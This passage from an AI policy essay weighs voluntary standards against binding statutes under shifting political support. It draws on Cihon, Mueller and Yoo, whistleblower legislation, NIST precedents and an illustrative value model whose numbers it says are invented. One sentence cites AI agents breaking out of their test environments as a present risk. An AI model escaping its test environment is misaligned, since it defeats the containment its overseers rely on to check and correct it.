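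State governments could fix the shortage of handovers. More federal documents would not, because the White House has changed parties only twice since 2019, and policies made under Biden have faced only the second change. Thirty-six states elected governors in November 2026, and the new governors will soon inherit AI laws and orders from their predecessors. AGORA still collects state documents case by case, so a researcher who wants to use those handovers would first need a complete list of what each state had in force before the handover.

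## When political support is unstable, are standards a better investment than binding rules?

Funders and legislators should consider a measure's effects as well as its survival. Companies may ignore a standard that outlasts several governments, and a law can prevent serious harm even if a new government repeals it within a few years. Some writers on AI policy would therefore prioritize standards, others would prioritize statutes, and a third group wants standards that later become law.

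### Standards first

Cihon (2019) made an early case for standards in *Standards for AI Governance*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cihon argued that international standards bodies already know how to settle disputes among experts, and that their work reaches places where national laws have no force. By 2017, organizations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard.

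A voluntary standard can become compulsory in several ways. World Trade Organization rules require members to use suitable international standards in their technical regulations, governments can require a standard in their contracts, and multinational companies can require their suppliers to follow it. A new government in one country can block only some of these routes.

Cihon also separated standards that companies want to follow, such as network protocols shared by phone makers, from those that need enforcement, such as pollution standards that bring a factory no direct gain. Costly standards can still spread if someone rewards compliance. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had more than 360,000 certificates in 2017, although certifying a single facility can cost over $100,000. Companies paid partly to improve their reputation with regulators. Cihon expected safety standards for basic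 AI research to be much harder to spread, because such research is far removed from any sale and the trade rules do not cover it.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025, Berkeley Technology Law Journal) makes the fullest recent case for private standards. It calls them a "second-best" option, meaning that policymakers should compare them with real regulators instead of ideal ones. Most of the expertise is in companies, where a new AI PhD can earn up to $800,000, and standards bodies can revise a text without a formal rulemaking. Competing standards also let users find out what works. For example, many people expected Bluetooth to connect home computers to networks, but Wi-Fi was faster and had a longer range. Under this approach, the government would mainly punish companies that falsely claim to follow a standard and keep large firms from abusing the standard-setting process.

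Mueller and Yoo accept that a company may gain nothing from adopting a standard on, for example, algorithmic bias. They answer that companies will adopt such standards to avoid regulation, and that existing laws on negligence and discrimination still apply. A company sued for negligence could cite its compliance with the standard as evidence of reasonable care.

When political support is low, companies have little reason to fear regulation, so voluntary standards lose force in the same years that legislators have few other options. Lawsuits remain possible, but they usually come after someone has been hurt.

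### The case against writing rules early

Mueller and Yoo also warn that early rules can lock a young technology into bad methods. Companies must follow an outdated requirement until the regulator changes it, and they have less reason to look for something better. European officials spent over a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each system would serve a particular purpose, and lawmakers had to rework the draft after ChatGPT came out. Mueller and Yoo also cite DeepSeek's R1, which led some commentators to say that the compute threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have been obsolete before it took effect.

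Both examples are somewhat weaker than they look. European lawmakers corrected their draft before it became law, so the result was a delay. A compute threshold that misses an efficient model still covers the largest ones, and it does not prescribe how engineers build them. Lock-in is a serious objection to rules that prescribe a particular test or design, but a much weaker one to a duty to publish a safety plan or a ban on firing whistleblowers.

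Standards can also come too early. In the 1980s, with support from many governments, the International Organization for Standardization planned a complete architecture for computer networks before engineers knew what would work. The architecture proved too complicated, and the internet grew on rival protocols that engineers had first tested in running software. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that soft law on AI has developed far faster than hard law, but warns that competing standards and certificates could lock in their users too.

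### Statutes first

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* starts from the opposite worry, that AI policy depends too much on whoever runs the executive branch. In engineering, a system degrades gracefully if it keeps working after a part fails, as when an airplane lands with one dead engine. The essay argues for laws that keep working under a president who dislikes them, and cites the quick end of Biden's AI order as a warning.

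Its main example is whistleblower protection. Most existing laws protect workers who report a crime or other violation, but an engineer may see a model do something dangerous that no law forbids. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

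Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect workers who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security vulnerability, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public. A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could sue the employer in federal court if the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, unless the worker had caused the delay in bad faith. A worker who wins could get the job back with double back pay. Employers could not make workers sign these rights away, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. As of August 2026, the bill had not become law.

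The 180-day limit stops a hostile Labor Department from delaying a complaint indefinitely, but the department could still reject it hastily on day 179. Asterisk acknowledges this but argues that the department would at least have to put its reasons on the record. Courts already know how the rule works because Congress used it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report fraud at listed companies.

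The essay also proposes giving Congress its own technical experts again, a role the Office of Technology Assessment filled from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. State attorneys general would get technical help through a federally funded network based at the Federal Trade Commission. The commission is an awkward choice because Executive Order 14365 enlists it against state AI laws. According to Asterisk, the network would probably need a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber. The essay acknowledges that spreading authority widely can slow good policies as well as bad ones.

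### Standards that become law

In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Liu treats soft law as a first stage in which governments can test an approach cheaply while the technology is changing, then make the parts that work compulsory.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is Liu's successful case. In 2016, officials reorganized the yearly security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions, a year before any order required agencies to use it. The order gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying the framework, and those that did badly risked losing part of their technology budgets. Companies adopted the framework too because government audits and contracts used its terms. Iowa, Connecticut and Utah later passed laws like Ohio's that give a legal defense to companies that follow recognized security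 standards.

Barack Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights failed. The White House published seven privacy principles in 2012 and planned to write them into law. Industry groups thought its 2015 draft bill would hold back innovation, while consumer groups found loopholes and objected that it would override stronger state laws. Nobody in Congress introduced it. Liu attributes the failure to the White House's limited powers. It could direct agencies and put conditions on contractors, but it had no similar control over companies that collected consumers' data.

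Two cases chosen for their contrast cannot show how often soft law becomes binding. In the successful case, much of that change also rested on an executive order and a budget memo, which a later president could have withdrawn, though the state laws were more secure. The government buys a great deal of AI, so it can apply the same kind of pressure through its contracts. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would do this by having the defense secretary write both reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

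A legislature can also combine the two forms in one law. The statute sets the duty, the penalty and the enforcer, and refers to a standard for the method. Suppose a law requires developers to use a recognized test to check whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. When researchers devise a better test, the standards body can adopt it without a vote in the legislature. This addresses much of the worry about lock-in, but it also lets whoever controls the standard change what the law requires, as in Texas.

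### An illustrative model

A simple model helps show where these positions disagree:

value = chance of adoption × effect per term × expected terms in force

A term here runs from one change of government to the next. If a policy has the same chance *s* of surviving each change, its expected lifetime is 1 + *s* + *s*² + … = 1/(1 − *s*) terms. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Standard | Binding rule |
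|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Effect per term | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of surviving each change (*s*) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected terms in force | 10 | 2.5 |
| Total value | 8 | 3.75 |
| Value in the next term only | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The standard has more than twice the rule's value over the long run, but the rule has nearly twice the standard's value in the next term. Their long-run values would be equal if the rule's chance of surviving each change of government rose to about 0.81.

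A 0.6 chance of surviving each change of government may well be too low for a statute. In Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums, just under 80% of the state policies that narrowly passed were still operating a century later. If there were ten changes of government in that century, the chance of surviving each was about 0.98. A rule that durable would score 12.5 even if its chance of adoption were only 5%. But AI statutes may be less durable if AI doesn't fade from public attention as those policies did.

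The model also holds a policy's effect constant while the policy is in force. A fixed rule, or a standard that nobody updates, can lose its effect as the technology changes, which would reduce its score.

### How soon will the serious risks arrive?

With the numbers in the table, the standard takes a long time to catch up.

| Terms counted | Standard | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
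| 3 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| No limit | 8 | 3.75 |

If the government changes every four years, the binding rule stays ahead of the standard for two decades. When later terms are given less weight, the standard is the better investment only if each term counts at least about 80% as much as the one before.

Some of the risks are already here, including AI agents that break out of their test environments. In 2019 Cihon cited forecasts that AI would match human performance on many tasks within a decade. On these numbers, someone who expects the worst dangers within the next two or three terms should prefer a binding rule. The argument for patience is stronger for slower problems, such as how hospitals and banks manage ordinary errors in their AI systems.

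The comparison assumes that standards and binding rules both take effect immediately. The EU's late standards and postponed duties for high-risk AI suggest that neither is reliably quick. A rule that takes effect only after the next election might do nothing during the term in which legislators passed it.

### How much does a voluntary standard change?

In the table, the standard has a fifth of the rule's effect. If its real effect were less than about a tenth of the rule's, the rule would be the better investment even in the long run.

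The evidence from AI companies is weak. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their 2023 commitments to the White House. The top six all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and Apple came last with 13%. Nobody monitored the commitments, so it is hard to tell whether they changed anything or whether careful companies were more willing to sign early. Wang and colleagues recommend specific commitments that suit each company's business and that the public can check.

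Experience in older industries suggests that companies can adopt a standard without achieving its aims. US chemical companies set up the Responsible Care program, whose codes covered pollution prevention. Between 1988 and 2001, plants owned by participating companies raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the program. The program did not require outside certification in those years. The environmental management standard ISO 14001 does require outside audits for certification, but the number of certificates measures how widely it spread, not how much pollution it prevented.

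Outside checks probably matter even when a standard is voluntary, because a company that must show an auditor its test results has less room to make empty claims than one that only publishes a statement. Whether companies follow a standard also depends on what it requires. They are likely to adopt a common format for labeling AI-made images if their customers' software needs it, but they have a reason to stop following a standard that makes them delay a profitable model.

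### Do standards lead to laws or replace them?

Companies may adopt a modest standard to prevent a stricter law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked participants whether they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, before and after describing voluntary action by companies. The action varied in depth (containers with 30% or 70% recycled material) and breadth (half or all of the companies taking part).

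All three groups became less interested in strict regulation. In simulations that Malhotra (2019) describes, supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. That fell to 4% when the whole industry made deep changes and to 16% when it made shallow ones. How widely companies changed mattered more than how deeply, so an industry could weaken support for a law with shallow changes if they were industry-wide.

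Suppose an adopted standard cut the rule's chance of adoption in the illustrative model by the same proportion, from 30% to about 7%. Pursuing both the standard and the rule would then be worth about 1.4 in the next term, slightly less than the 1.5 from pursuing the rule alone. Over the long run, pursuing both would still be worth far more, about 9.5 compared with 3.75 for the rule alone. If the standard raised the rule's chance to 45%, pursuing both would be worth 2.9 in the next term.

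The experiment on recycled packaging is limited evidence about frontier AI and about how Congress would vote. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which presents a formal model of firms, activists and regulators, reaches a broadly similar result. It finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

The history of AI policy so far better supports the idea that standards lead to laws. Safety frameworks, for example, began as company policies and became state law. Camden reported that voluntary promises did not satisfy the House members who pressed their leaders for action after the breach at Hugging Face. Promises may reduce the demand for law until something goes wrong, and then give legislators a text to copy, but there are too few cases to test this.

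A funder can influence whether a standard is later enforced. A future legislature can more easily enforce specific, checkable requirements than a broad statement of principles, which mostly gives companies something to sign. Liu's examples suggest that a standard also needs backing from someone with power over companies, such as a large buyer or a state legislature.

### Protecting a rule from a hostile executive

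A statute's survival in text does little good if officials can keep it from working. Legislators can prepare for this when they draft it.

| What officials might do | Protection in the statute | Example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall a complaint | Let the person go to court after a deadline | The whistleblower bill's 180 days | A hasty rejection |
| Never write the regulations | Set a duty that applies automatically | The 1984 US law on hazardous waste | The automatic duty may be crude |
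| Decline to enforce | Let states or injured people sue | Asterisk's plan to help state attorneys general | States vary in money and expertise |
| Rewrite the standard | Accept several standards, including an international one | Colorado's 2024 AI law | Companies can pick the easiest |
| Stop publishing results | Require publication on fixed dates | Inventories of agencies' AI uses | Agencies can publish fewer details |
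| Withhold expert advice | Give the legislature its own experts | Office of Technology Assessment | The legislature can cut its funding |

The hazardous waste law is a useful model for AI. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for different wastes by fixed dates. If the agency missed the last date, companies could no longer put the untreated waste in landfills. Delay would have hurt the companies, so they had a reason to want the agency to finish. An AI statute could similarly require every covered developer to hire an outside auditor if the agency had not issued more precise rules by a certain date.

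Automatic duties matter because most AI laws have few of the regulations that usually supply the details. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 101 laws, strategies and other documents, and only six were regulations made under a statute. Half the jurisdictions had no binding AI instrument of their own, although France and Germany apply EU law directly. If a statute leaves its scope to regulations, officials can limit the statute by not writing them.

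These protections can also preserve a bad rule, and Peterson's model of AI-assisted review gives reason to worry that a hostile successor could learn to exploit some procedures. Rights for outsiders, such as the right to sue, are less vulnerable to such exploitation than fixed internal reviews because the government does not control who uses them.

### What each position advises

None of these writers set out a full plan for both good and bad political conditions, but their arguments imply one.

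| Position | When support is high | When support is low |
|---|---|---|
| Standards first | Legislators fund testing research, punish false claims of compliance and keep the threat of regulation credible. Funders pay public-interest experts to join committees. | Legislators protect NIST's budget. Funders move more of their work to international bodies. |
| Statutes first | Legislators pass enforceable rights with several enforcers and an early start date. Funders support drafting and cross-party coalitions. | Legislators prepare bills and add narrow provisions to larger ones. Funders turn to the states and to defending existing laws in court. |
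| Standards that become law | Legislators make tested practices compulsory and refer to updatable standards. Funders pay for evidence about which practices work. | Legislators use contracts and audits. Funders help write standards precise enough for a later law to cite. |

The model gives some support to changing strategy with political conditions. With the other numbers unchanged, the rule becomes the better investment once its chance of adoption passes 64%. NIST can publish guidance in most years, whereas a majority willing to pass an AI law may last only one session. A legislator with such a majority should usually use it to do what only a statute can, such as giving workers a right to sue or setting penalties. When there is no majority, standards are a sensible use of time, especially if someone is also drafting a law that could later refer to them.

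A statute can cause losses that the model leaves out. The House draft of June 2026 would have written existing federal programs into law, but it would also have barred state AI laws for three years (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A legislator would have to subtract the value of those state laws from whatever the federal programs gained.

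Support in Congress for regulating AI is higher at the end of 2026 than a year earlier, but it is far from secure. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but expected slow progress. Two days after the midterms, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress was calling on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Trump's veto power still favors narrow provisions with sponsors in both parties, such as the whistleblower bill.
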